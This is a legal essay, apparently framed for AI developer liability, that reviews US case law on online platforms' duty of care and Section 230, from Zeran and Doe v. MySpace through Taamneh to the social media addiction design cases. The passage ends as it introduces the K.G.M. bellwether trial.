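# Online platform no-duty precedents as a template for AI developer liability

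## Doe v. MySpace and the two defences of online services, 1996 to 2008

American courts have long had to decide when a company must pay for harm caused by one of its users. A stranger posts lies about someone on a message board, or a teenager meets an attacker through a social network, and the victim sues the company that ran the service. Companies usually answer with two defences. The first, from tort law, is that the company owed the victim no duty of care, meaning it had no legal obligation to take reasonable care for the victim's safety. Without that duty, a negligence claim fails. The second is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars many claims over material that users supply, even where a duty exists.

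Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face negligence suits, so rulings on the two defences, Section 230 and the absence of a duty of care, matter to them. In *Doe v. MySpace*, a case about the sexual assault of a fourteen-year-old girl in Texas, the trial judge accepted both defences in 2007. The appeal court accepted only the Section 230 defence in 2008 and left the question of duty open, although the case is known as authority for both.

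### Negligence and the duty to protect

To win a negligence case in Texas, a plaintiff must show a duty, a breach of it, and damage that the breach proximately caused, meaning that the link between them is close enough for the law to recognize. In *Doe v. MySpace, Inc*, the trial judge, Sparks (2007), added that the judge decides whether a duty exists. A judge who finds no duty can therefore end the case before a jury hears any evidence.

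Liability depends largely on whether the defendant did something careless or merely failed to help. Suppose a woman sees a stranger trying the front door of the house opposite. She does nothing, and the stranger gets in and attacks the family. Her inaction is nonfeasance, a failure to protect people from a risk she did not create, and tort law usually imposes no liability for it, even if she could easily have phoned for help. If she had borrowed the family's key that morning and left the door unlocked, she would have increased the danger through her own carelessness, which is misfeasance, and a court might hold her liable. If the house were an inn and she were the innkeeper, her special relationship with her guests would oblige her to take reasonable care to protect them, even from dangers she did not create.

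A special relationship can also exist with the wrongdoer. For instance, Texas law may require an employer to control an employee, or a parent to control a child. Someone suing a website tries to show that the company resembles the innkeeper or the borrower of the key, while the company argues that it resembles the neighbour.

### Section 230 and its tests

Congress passed Section 230 largely in reaction to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. *Zeran v. America Online* (Wilkinson, 1997) recounts that the New York court held Prodigy to the strict standard of an original publisher for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would have been safer, and Congress wanted to remove that incentive not to moderate.

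The operative provision of the U.S. Code section *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, subsection (c)(1), bars treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Negligence is a matter of state law, and subsection (e)(3) rules out liability under any state law that is inconsistent with the section. Subsection (c)(2)(A) separately protects good-faith efforts to restrict access to objectionable material.

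A company that invokes (c)(1) must therefore meet three conditions. The company must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of the offending information, and someone else must have provided that information. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Texas District Court Extends § 230 Immunity to Social Networking Sites* (2007), sets out these conditions.

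The broad reading of the statute began with a lawsuit over a prank. On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The advertisement gave buyers the name "Ken" and the home phone number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle. Zeran ran his business from that number and could not change it. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts and failing to screen out later ones.

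Wilkinson, writing for the Fourth Circuit, a regional federal appeal court, held that Section 230 bars suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding to publish, withdraw or alter something. Zeran had argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a bookseller, who becomes liable on learning that a book is defamatory. Wilkinson answered that a distributor is one kind of publisher. He added that liability on notice would push services to delete whatever anybody complained about, and would penalise them for screening posts, since every search might turn up something they then had to judge. He also rejected Zeran's attempt to frame the claim as negligence, calling it "indistinguishable from a garden variety defamation action".

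That last step was sound on Zeran's facts, because publication is an element of defamation and a suit over a defamatory post can hardly avoid treating the defendant as a publisher. The step is less obviously right for torts without that element, such as negligence. But the Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 1998, and many other federal courts followed Zeran (Hudson, 2009, *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*).

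In 2003, the Third Circuit extended the reasoning beyond defamation. John Green, an AOL subscriber who represented himself, alleged that another user had sent him a "punter", a program that froze his computer, and that users had insulted and impersonated him in a chat room. He put the damage from the punter at about $400 and claimed that AOL had negligently failed to police its network. In *Green v. America Online*, Rosenn (2003) held that decisions about the "monitoring, screening, and deletion" of content are part of a publisher's role. Rosenn also counted the punter signal as "information" under the statute, and so treated Green's failure-to-protect claim over his disabled computer as a publishing claim.

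In April 2008 the Ninth Circuit limited the protection for online services. Roommates.com, a site that matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one, required subscribers to disclose their sex, sexual orientation and whether children would live in the home, and to state their preferences on the same points. It used the answers to filter searches and email alerts. Two housing groups sued under fair housing law. Kozinski (2008), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, held that a service helps to develop unlawful content, and loses its protection, if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Lawyers call this the material contribution test.

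Kozinski distinguished contributing to what makes content unlawful from supplying "neutral tools". An ordinary search engine contributes nothing to whatever is unlawful about a user's search for "white roommate". An editor who corrects a user's spelling stays protected, but loses that protection by deleting the word "not" from a sentence saying that a named person did not steal a painting, because the deletion makes the sentence libellous. On this approach, Roommates.com lost its protection for the compulsory questions, the profiles it built from the answers, and the filtering. It kept protection for an open text box headed "Additional Comments", even though some subscribers used the box to demand a tenant of a particular race, because the site had not asked for such demands. Kozinski added that close cases should be decided in the website's favour.

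Three of the eleven judges dissented in part. Judge McKeown wrote for them that the majority had confused whether the site broke housing law with whether it had immunity. She also wrote that sorting and searching users' information is what interactive services do.

The material contribution test determines who made the content, but not whether a claim is about content at all, which was the issue in *Doe v. MySpace*.

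### The suit against MySpace

MySpace was then the most visited website in the United States. Members had to say that they were at least fourteen, and the site hid the profiles of fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds from strangers by default. A thirteen-year-old girl, named Julie Doe in the court records, joined in the summer of 2005 and gave her age as eighteen, which made her profile public. A nineteen-year-old member contacted her in April 2006, when she was fourteen. According to *A Fourteen-Year-Old Girl's Suit Against MySpace* (Ramasastry, 2006), the original complaint alleged that he had posed as a high school senior on a football team. She gave him her phone number, against the site's rules, and they talked by phone for several weeks. They met on 12 May, and by the family's account he sexually assaulted her in a parking lot. Police arrested him, and he faced a felony charge.

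Her mother sued MySpace and its parent, News Corporation. According to the complaint, about 22 percent of MySpace's visitors were minors and the company marketed itself to them. The family also said that MySpace knew of earlier assaults by its members and should have verified ages. At a hearing in February 2007 their lawyer, Jason Itkin, pointed to Aristotle, a company that could check a name, zip code and birth year against public databases. Judge Sparks doubted that driver's licences would be a good alternative, because many people with fake ones came up for sentencing every Friday.

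Itkin told the judge repeatedly that the family had no complaint about anything the two had written to each other. The family wanted MySpace to "keep the foxes out of the hen house". It also gave up its claims of fraud and misrepresentation, leaving only negligence. Eric Goldman, a law professor and firm defender of Section 230, thought this concession doomed the family's case. He wrote in an addendum to his blog post *MySpace Suit for Liability for Sexual Assault Dismissed* (2007) that it put the case squarely under *Zeran*.

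### What each court decided

Sparks dismissed the negligence claims, holding that Section 230(c)(1) barred them. In the alternative, he relied on the protection for good-faith screening in Section 230(c)(2)(A) to the extent that the family was attacking ineffective age checks. As a separate ground, he found that MySpace had owed Julie Doe no duty under Texas tort law.

The judge started from the general rule that nobody has a duty to protect others from a third person's crimes. The family had alleged no special relationship between MySpace and either user, and the assault had happened offline, in a place MySpace did not control. The family relied mainly on premises liability. A Texas property owner must protect visitors against foreseeable crimes on the property, and the family argued that a website is a kind of property too and that the earlier assaults had put MySpace on notice.

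Sparks refused to extend the rule to "virtual premises". The family had cited no case that did so, and MySpace charged its users nothing. He said a duty to establish every applicant's age, with liability for mistakes, would "stop MySpace's business in its tracks". He drew on *Doe v. GTE Corp.*, a 2003 Seventh Circuit decision about athletes secretly filmed undressing in a locker room. That court had compared the companies hosting the images to a parcel carrier or a telephone company, neither of which has to find out what its customers are doing. Sparks concluded that if anyone had a duty to protect Julie Doe, "it was her parents ..."

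The carrier comparison fits only part of what MySpace did, because a telephone company does not invite its customers to post photographs of themselves and then let strangers search for them by location and interest. The argument from burden has a different weakness, which the Harvard comment pointed out. Sparks supported it by saying that Congress had chosen to protect this avenue of communication, so his ruling on duty relies on Section 230, and a judge could not use that support when the defendant falls outside the statute. The family had also cited a Texas decision for an exception where the crime is a foreseeable result of the defendant's own negligence, which is close to a misfeasance argument. Sparks said that no exception applied and did not discuss that one separately.

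The family appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, and lost again in May 2008. On the last page of *Doe v. MySpace Inc*, Clement (2008) explained that (c)(1) was enough to dispose of the case, so she did not reach (c)(2) and left open whether the family would have had a good negligence claim in Texas without Section 230. The digest by Samson, *Jane Doe v. Myspace Inc. and News Corporation*, reads the ruling the same way. The opinion's opening, read alone, suggests that the court approved both defences, because it notes that the trial judge relied on both the statute and Texas common law and then says that the court affirmed.

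*Doe v. MySpace* is therefore weaker authority for "no duty" than its reputation suggests. The case's only no-duty ruling was an alternative ground given by one federal trial judge applying Texas law. No other court has to follow that ruling, and the Texas Supreme Court has final authority over Texas tort law.

The family also argued on appeal that MySpace had partly developed the content through its profile questionnaire and search features. A similar argument had succeeded against Roommates.com six weeks earlier. Clement remarked that nothing in the record supported the claim, but the panel declined to decide it because the family had never raised it before the trial judge. Later in 2008, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to The IT Law Wiki.

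### Whether an age check is publishing

Both courts used causation to treat a claim about a missing safety measure as a claim about publishing. Sparks reasoned that if MySpace had not published the pair's communications, including a phone number, they would never have met and the assault would not have happened, so the suit was really directed at MySpace in its "publishing, editorial, and/or screening capacities". Clement agreed, relying on *Green*, where the Third Circuit had recast a similar complaint as one about publishing. She wrote that the family's allegations were "merely another way of claiming that MySpace was liable for publishing the communications".

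The obvious objection is that a company can check an applicant's age before the applicant has written a word, without reading, removing or rearranging anything. *Texas District Court Extends § 230 Immunity to Social Networking Sites* treats the case as one of poor website security and argues that Congress meant to protect publishers in that role, not to shield website operators from every negligence claim. It adds that blanket immunity would remove the legal incentive to invest in safety, which was one of the things Congress hoped to encourage. The comment nonetheless agrees with Sparks that MySpace had breached no duty, so it disagrees with him about which defence should have won. This is a little awkward, since the comment also maintains that anyone who knowingly creates a risk has a duty to protect people from it.

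Defenders of the ruling worry that plaintiffs would abuse an exception for failure-to-protect claims. Goldman (2008), in *MySpace Gets 230 Win in Fifth Circuit*, called such claims thinly disguised complaints about a site's editorial practices. Almost anyone hurt by a post can say that the site should have had better safeguards, and Zeran had also pleaded negligence. The Digital Media Law Project's *MySpace Wins Important CDA 230 Case in Fifth Circuit* conceded that real safety claims would be hard to distinguish from disguised speech claims, but considered this case a real safety claim. Even Goldman thought that MySpace should feel a strong moral obligation to reduce teenagers' misuse of the site.

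The defenders have a point about part of what the family wanted. Itkin complained that the two should never have been able to meet, and people on a social network meet by reading profiles and sending messages. A rule that stops adults from messaging children governs who may communicate with whom, which comes close to an editorial choice. An age check at registration is less like one. The causal argument covers both. Because nearly every injury that begins on a social network involves a message, the argument would also excuse almost any carelessness by the company that runs the network. It seems better to ask what the supposed duty would have required the company to do. Comparing a birth year with a public database does not require reviewing anyone's speech. Later plaintiffs drew a similar distinction by suing over the design of the product.

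The 2008 ruling has narrowly survived in the Fifth Circuit. A fifteen-year-old boy whose teacher had sent him sexually explicit material on Snapchat sued Snap, the app's owner. He alleged that the app's design encouraged minors to lie about their age and that its self-deleting messages helped adults prey on them. As Goldman recounts in *Many Fifth Circuit Judges Hope to Eviscerate Section 230*, the panel upheld the dismissal in three pages because his argument was "contrary to the law of our circuit", and it cited *Doe v. MySpace*. In December 2023 the full court voted 8 to 7 against rehearing the case. Elrod (2023), one of the three judges on the MySpace panel, dissented and called the circuit's interpretation of Section 230 "atextual", in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seven Fifth Circuit Judges Argue for Reading § 230 Narrowly*. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.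 Thomas dissented in *Doe v. Snap, Inc*, objecting that the Court had chosen not to address whether social media platforms "can be held responsible for their own misconduct".

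## Twitter v. Taamneh and liability for failing to stop a user's crime, 2019 to 2026

The Fifth Circuit avoided the question of duty in *Doe v. MySpace*. Eleven years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, answered it in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*. Ultimate Software ran Experience Project, a site where people posted anonymously in groups with names such as "I like dogs" and "I Love Heroin". Its software analysed their posts to recommend other groups, and the site emailed members when someone posted in a group where they were active. Wesley Greer asked in a heroin group where he could buy the drug in Jacksonville, Florida, and the site alerted him when a dealer replied. On 18 August 2015 Greer bought what he thought was heroin. It contained fentanyl, a stronger opioid, and he died the next day.

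The judges ruled against his mother, Kristanalea Dyroff, on both defences. They held that Section 230 protected the recommendations and alerts, because these were tools for passing on users' posts and not content themselves. They also rejected her claim that the company should have warned Greer, finding that it had no duty to do so. In California, a defendant who makes the plaintiff's position worse commits misfeasance and owes an ordinary duty of care. The judges found no misfeasance, because the site recommended groups and sent alerts in the same way regardless of what a group discussed. They added that no website could function if neutral help with communication created a duty. Goldman, in *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, took this as an emphatic rejection of a general duty of care. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's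 *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group Inc* (2020).

The reasoning has a gap, because equal treatment shows only that the company did not single Greer out, while the test was whether it made him worse off. An automatic email telling an addict that a dealer has replied could make the addict worse off, even if dog lovers get the same kind of email. The fear that websites would stop functioning also seems overstated, since a duty requires only reasonable care and a jury might have found that the company had taken it. Still, *Dyroff* gave platforms an appellate ruling on duty, which *MySpace* had not, although it does not bind California state courts.

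### The Istanbul attack and the claim against the platforms

The Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) is the best-known ruling on a platform's failure to stop its users' crimes. In the early hours of 1 January 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov, acting for the Islamic State (ISIS), fired more than 120 rounds into a crowd at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, killing 39 people and injuring 69. Relatives of one of the dead, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube.

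Before the Supreme Court, the family relied on the Antiterrorism Act of 1990 rather than negligence. The Act lets US nationals injured by an act of international terrorism sue for three times their losses. In 2016 Congress extended it to anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance", if a designated foreign terrorist organization was behind the attack. The family alleged that ISIS had for years used the three platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended its videos to people likely to watch them. They also alleged that the companies had known about ISIS's activity and done too little. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived it.

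### From six factors to culpable participation

Congress had named *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision by the federal appeal court in Washington, as a model for the new liability. Bernard Welch, a burglar, had killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. The court held Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, liable for the death, although she was not there and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing. She had kept the books for Welch's trade in stolen goods, had his customers make out their cheques to her, and falsified her tax returns, while he melted down precious metal in a garage furnace at their home.

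Under Halberstam v. Welch, aiding-and-abetting liability required a wrongful act by the person the defendant helped, the defendant's general awareness of playing a part in something unlawful, and knowing and substantial assistance. To decide whether assistance was substantial, the court weighed six factors: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

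Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, objected that the Ninth Circuit had treated the six factors as unrelated questions. In his view, they all serve to identify "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Courts must also weigh knowledge and assistance together, so the less help a defendant gave, the stronger the evidence of guilty intent must be. Thomas feared that a looser rule would make liable a bystander who watches a robbery without calling the police, or someone who merely delivers a criminal's mail.

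The family also argued that helping ISIS in general was enough for liability, while the companies argued that their help had to be strictly linked to the nightclub attack. Thomas rejected both positions, holding that a defendant must have assisted the attack itself but need not have known its details. For example, someone who helps a gang break into a building at night may be liable if the others light torches to see by and accidentally burn it down. Help can also be so deliberate and constant that it contributes to everything the wrongdoer does, as Hamilton's did, because Welch relied on her to turn each night's haul into usable money.

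### Why the allegations failed

The family met the first two *Halberstam* requirements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities. The claim failed on the third. ISIS had opened accounts and uploaded videos on the same terms as everybody else, and Thomas saw nothing blameworthy in offering the public a service that criminals also use. He compared the platforms to mobile phone networks, which drug dealers use. He regarded the recommendation algorithms as just part of the platforms' infrastructure because, on the family's own account, they matched any video with whoever was likely to watch it, and so appeared "agnostic" about its content.

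The companies' knowledge that ISIS was using their sites was also not enough. The family did not allege that Masharipov had ever used Facebook, YouTube or Twitter, or that ISIS had planned the attack on those sites. Because the connection was so remote, the family needed a strong reason to think that the companies were trying to help, and they offered none. Thomas added that their theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world. The family also alleged that Google had approved some ISIS videos for a share of advertising revenue, but they did not say how much money ISIS received or how many accounts Google had approved.

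The passage on duty matters most for later negligence suits. Thomas said that because the family complained mainly of a failure to act, their claims might have had more force if they had identified an independent duty in tort to remove ISIS's content. He concluded that they had identified no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers after discovering that they used its service for crime, citing *Doe v. GTE*, the locker-room case that Judge Sparks had drawn on in *MySpace*. But he added that such a duty may exist in some situations and that the Court need not resolve the issue. Even if the companies had owed one, he wrote, their "distant inaction" would not amount to aiding and abetting the attack. A company that cites *Taamneh* as proof that platforms owe no duty is therefore relying on a point that the Court expressly left open.

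### The limits of the ruling

A plaintiff who cannot prove aiding and abetting may well be able to prove negligence. Aiding and abetting requires knowingly taking part in someone else's wrong, whereas a company can be negligent without intending harm if it ignored a risk that a reasonable company would have reduced. State courts, not the US Supreme Court, have the last word on the duties that state tort law imposes.

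Even in aiding-and-abetting cases, the Court left open the possibility of liability on stronger facts, in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*. A business might be liable if it provided a routine service to terrorists in an unusual way or sold them especially dangerous goods. A platform might also be liable if it "consciously and selectively" promoted one terrorist group's content. For comparison, Thomas cited a New Jersey case about a newspaper that ran job advertisements discriminating by sex. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the newspaper itself had set up separate columns for men and women.

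Justice Jackson joined the opinion but called it "narrow in important respects". SCOTUSblog quotes her warning that different allegations and records might lead to different conclusions. She also remarked on the Court's use of general principles of tort and criminal law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* suggests that she may have noticed how broadly lawyers could read Thomas's opinion.

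The Court did not interpret Section 230 either. It had agreed to do so in a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, where Justice Gorsuch raised the question of AI-generated text at oral argument. But it decided *Gonzalez* in a brief unsigned opinion on the same ground as *Taamneh*, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains. The justices set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told it to reconsider the case in light of *Taamneh*, according to the Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps Decision* (2023). *Dyroff*, which held that Section 230 covers recommendations, remained the law in the Ninth Circuit.

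### Whether recommending is an act

Thomas wrote that once the algorithms were running, the companies at most "stood back and watched". This is hard to reconcile with how recommendation systems work. Engineers decide what the system should reward, and it then shows particular videos to particular people, who may never have searched for them. That makes the companies more like a librarian who takes a pamphlet to the reader most likely to be persuaded by it than one who passively leaves it on the shelf.

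Portraying platforms as passive may also cause trouble for them. Brookings' *The long reach of Taamneh* calls the decision largely a victory for platforms and predicts that it will influence cases far beyond terrorism because it rests on general tort law. But Texas soon relied on the decision to defend a state law that requires platforms to carry posts they would rather remove. Texas argued that if platforms are indifferent to what they carry, they have no First Amendment interest in enforcing editorial policies.

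The best reply is that recommending is an act, but not one aimed at helping ISIS. Thomas described building the platforms and setting up the algorithms as the companies' only "affirmative" conduct, and he found no act aimed at helping ISIS. A Volokh Conspiracy post defends the ruling on the ground that the companies sold an off-the-shelf service and treated ISIS no better than any other user. The wording of the statute would have allowed a broader reading, since a company may know that its ordinary service is substantially helping a criminal, but the post says the Court was right to reject it. YouTube also has to put the videos it receives, about 500 hours' worth a minute, in some order, and if that counted as substantial assistance, it would be assisting all of its users all of the time.

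This reply is convincing for aiding and abetting, which requires a culpable state of mind, but much weaker for negligence. A carmaker that fits the same faulty brakes to every car treats all its customers alike, but fitting those brakes is not nonfeasance.

### A gun case and a copyright case

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court applied *Taamneh* to companies that make physical products. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, mostly in negligence, for failing to keep their guns from drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, but makes an exception where a manufacturer knowingly broke a gun law and so caused the harm. Mexico tried to use the exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Mexico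 had not plausibly alleged this.

Kagan drew on *Taamneh* for the rule that aiding and abetting usually requires misfeasance, unless the defendant had an independent duty to act. She also wrote that a plaintiff who alleges help with a whole category of crimes, rather than particular ones, must show correspondingly pervasive help. She contrasted the gun manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It also gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy, even after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The gun manufacturers sold to independent distributors, and Mexico could not name the rogue dealers further down the chain.

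Mexico also objected to the design of the guns, which included military-style rifles, pistols with names such as "El Jefe", and guns whose serial numbers criminals could remove. Kagan answered that many law-abiding people buy the rifles and pistols too, and that the manufacturers did not become accomplices by failing to make serial numbers harder to remove when federal law did not require it. Mexico had to prove complicity because the gun statute otherwise barred its negligence claims. Plaintiffs suing over the design of other products do not face that statute, so the ruling should discourage them less.

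The copyright case concerned Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a contractor for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

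The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The result resembles *Taamneh*, but Thomas did not cite it. He relied on copyright precedents, including the 1984 ruling that protected Sony's Betamax video recorder because it had substantial lawful uses. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have discarded a test based on knowledge and material contribution, which appeals courts had used for more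 than fifty years.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, reached the same result by applying *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. She criticised the majority's rule because it would protect even a provider that sells a connection to a customer who admits that another company cut him off for piracy. In her view, a court may infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge, as when someone hands a gun to a person certain to shoot somebody with it. Cox's knowledge was not specific enough, because each notice identified a connection and the infringer could have been anyone in a household or a hospital.

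In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, Mann expects the decision to make it much harder to sue internet providers over what their customers do, and can imagine lawyers citing it in disputes about "errant AI actors". Sotomayor's approach, which only two justices endorsed, would give less protection to a company that knows which user it is dealing with and can see what they are doing.

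## The social media addiction cases and the turn to product design, 2021 to 2026

The plaintiffs in *MySpace*, *Dyroff* and *Taamneh* all complained that a company had failed to stop its users from doing harm. From 2021, plaintiffs did better with design claims, in which they blamed the way a company built its product rather than what users posted on it. A design claim does not obviously treat the company as the publisher of somebody else's words, so Section 230 may not apply. Careless design is also misfeasance, which makes a duty of care much easier to establish.

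### The speed filter

Snapchat once offered a filter that showed how fast the user was moving. Many users believed that Snap, the app's maker, would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour, and Snap allegedly knew of this belief. Several young men died when their car left the road at more than 100 miles per hour while one of them had the filter open. Their parents sued Snap. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023).

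The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred the parents' suit and dismissed it, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. Snap could have met its alleged duty to design its product with reasonable care by removing the filter, without changing or taking down anything a user had posted.

The Ninth Circuit had used similar reasoning in 2016 in *Doe v. Internet Brands*. An aspiring model said men had used a modelling website to lure her to a fake audition, where she was assaulted. She alleged that the website's owner knew of the scheme from an outside source and should have warned her. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the company could have given a warning without investigating or altering any post.

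In both decisions, the court considered what the alleged duty would require the company to do, whereas the *MySpace* courts had relied on causation. *Lemmon* was an easy case for the newer approach because the filter was Snap's own and could be dangerous even if nobody posted anything. Most people who say that social media harmed them, by contrast, were looking at other people's posts, which a company's software had chosen for them. *Lemmon* also settled only the Section 230 defence.

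### Whether a recommendation is the company's own speech

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the challenge to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect that recommendation. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from a few weeks earlier, which treated a platform's curation of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's own expression, it is not information from someone else. The judges suggested that they might have ruled differently if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

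The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff's father was one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Roof by feeding him racist material. The court, which had also decided *Zeran*, held that arranging and sorting other people's material is part of publishing it, much as choosing what goes on the front page is part of publishing a newspaper. It added that she had not adequately alleged that Facebook caused the murders.

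The Fourth Circuit's reading fits the statute better. Every publisher expresses something by choosing what to print, so if choosing turned other people's words into the publisher's own, Section 230 would protect very little. *Anderson* also relies heavily on *Moody*, where the Supreme Court expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave online. But the newspaper comparison is imperfect, because an editor does not design a separate front page for each reader based on how long that reader is likely to keep looking.

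### Which features the plaintiffs could sue over

Thousands of families, school districts and governments have sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, along with Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, alleging that the companies designed their apps to addict children. The federal suits are in a multidistrict litigation, MDL 3047, in which Judge Gonzalez Rogers handles pretrial proceedings for cases from across the country. Judge Carolyn Kuhl manages a parallel group of California state cases, JCCP 5255, in Los Angeles.

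In the federal cases, the companies argued that Section 230 barred all the main claims, and the families argued that it barred none. In November 2023, Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions as "all or nothing". For each alleged defect, she asked whether a company could fix it without changing how it published users' posts.

| Part of the app | Section 230 did not bar claims about | Section 230 barred claims about |
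|---|---|---|
| Age and parents | Weak age checks; weak parental controls; not notifying parents | |
| Time spent | No tools for users to limit their own time | No default time limits; no blocks at night or during school hours |
| Feeds | | Endless feeds and autoplay; algorithms that promote addictive use |
| Notifications | Timing of notices about the company's own content | Timing of notices about other users' content |
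| Pictures and messages | Filters that alter a person's appearance; not labelling filtered pictures | Short or disappearing posts; private messaging |
| Contact with strangers | Poor tools for reporting predators and child sexual abuse material | Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers; publishing children's locations |
| Leaving | Making accounts hard to delete | |

Gonzalez Rogers then rejected one of the surviving claims on First Amendment grounds. It concerned the timing of notifications, such as those about the awards Snap gives frequent users, and she saw no way to fix the alleged defect without changing when and how much the company spoke. The order is inconsistent about default time limits, listing them first among the barred claims and later among those that survived.

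Her reasoning on filters follows *Lemmon* closely. The families said that children were harmed by seeing their own altered faces, whether or not they posted the pictures. On age checks, she distinguished *MySpace*, saying that the family there wanted to keep children off the site, whereas these families also wanted companies to tell parents that a child was using their platforms.

In an earlier Oregon case, a judge had allowed a suit against Omegle, a site that paired a girl with an adult stranger who then abused her. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because the conversation did not yet exist when Omegle made the match, while Snapchat and Facebook introduced children to strangers by recommending profiles that people had already written. The danger to the child is the same, since in both cases a company's software puts her in touch with an adult.

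The families' best argument about algorithms was that the companies had "automated attention farming". They objected to software that served whatever would keep a child watching longest, not to any particular video. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a company's motive makes no difference if its conduct is publishing. Otherwise, she wrote, any website that makes money by holding people's interest would lose its protection. That is a fair objection to a test based on motive, but it does not show that every remedy for compulsive use would restrict publishing. For example, a company could pause an endless feed every twenty minutes and ask whether the user wanted to continue, without removing any posts.

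The ruling was less favourable to the companies than it looks in the table, because Gonzalez Rogers let the families argue that the companies should have warned users about all the alleged defects, including those in the right-hand column. The companies had barely addressed the warning claims, but her reasoning did not depend on that, since a company can warn parents that an endless feed is habit-forming without changing the feed.

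A month earlier, Kuhl had gone further in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). She allowed the negligence claim to proceed and did not rule out claims about infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as a user moves down the page. Infinite scroll could therefore support a design claim in Los Angeles but not in the federal court in Oakland.

### What each judge decided about duty

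Gonzalez Rogers based the duty on product liability law. The companies said their apps were services, while the families treated each app as a whole as a product. She again analyzed the apps feature by feature, and held that the companies, as product makers, owed users a duty to design reasonably safe products and to warn of known dangers. She did not accept a further duty to protect users from one another.

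Kuhl held that the apps were not products, so the families had to rely on ordinary negligence. By allowing that claim, she accepted that they had adequately alleged a duty. According to The Star's *Kids suing social media over addiction find a win amid losses* (2023), she noted an "obvious inequality" between "unsophisticated minors" and companies with "total control over how their platforms functioned". The families also alleged that the companies knew the physical harms were foreseeable and substantial. These considerations concern the companies' own conduct and do not require a special relationship.

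The judge considered harm by other users separately, when the companies asked her to strike allegations about child predators, child sexual abuse material and dangerous challenges. The companies relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment (*Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike*, 2024), so the dispute was about whether federal law protected them, not whether they had a general duty to control their users.

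Both judges left intact the old rule that a platform need not protect people from its other users. They avoided it by treating a compulsive habit as something the company had helped to cause. This reasoning works well for a child who cannot stop scrolling, but less well for one whom a stranger has assaulted, even if bad design made their meeting more likely.

### The K.G.M. trial

The first Californian bellwether trial, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what the other cases were worth, concerned a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She said Instagram, YouTube and TikTok had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Meta, Google and ByteDance asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial.

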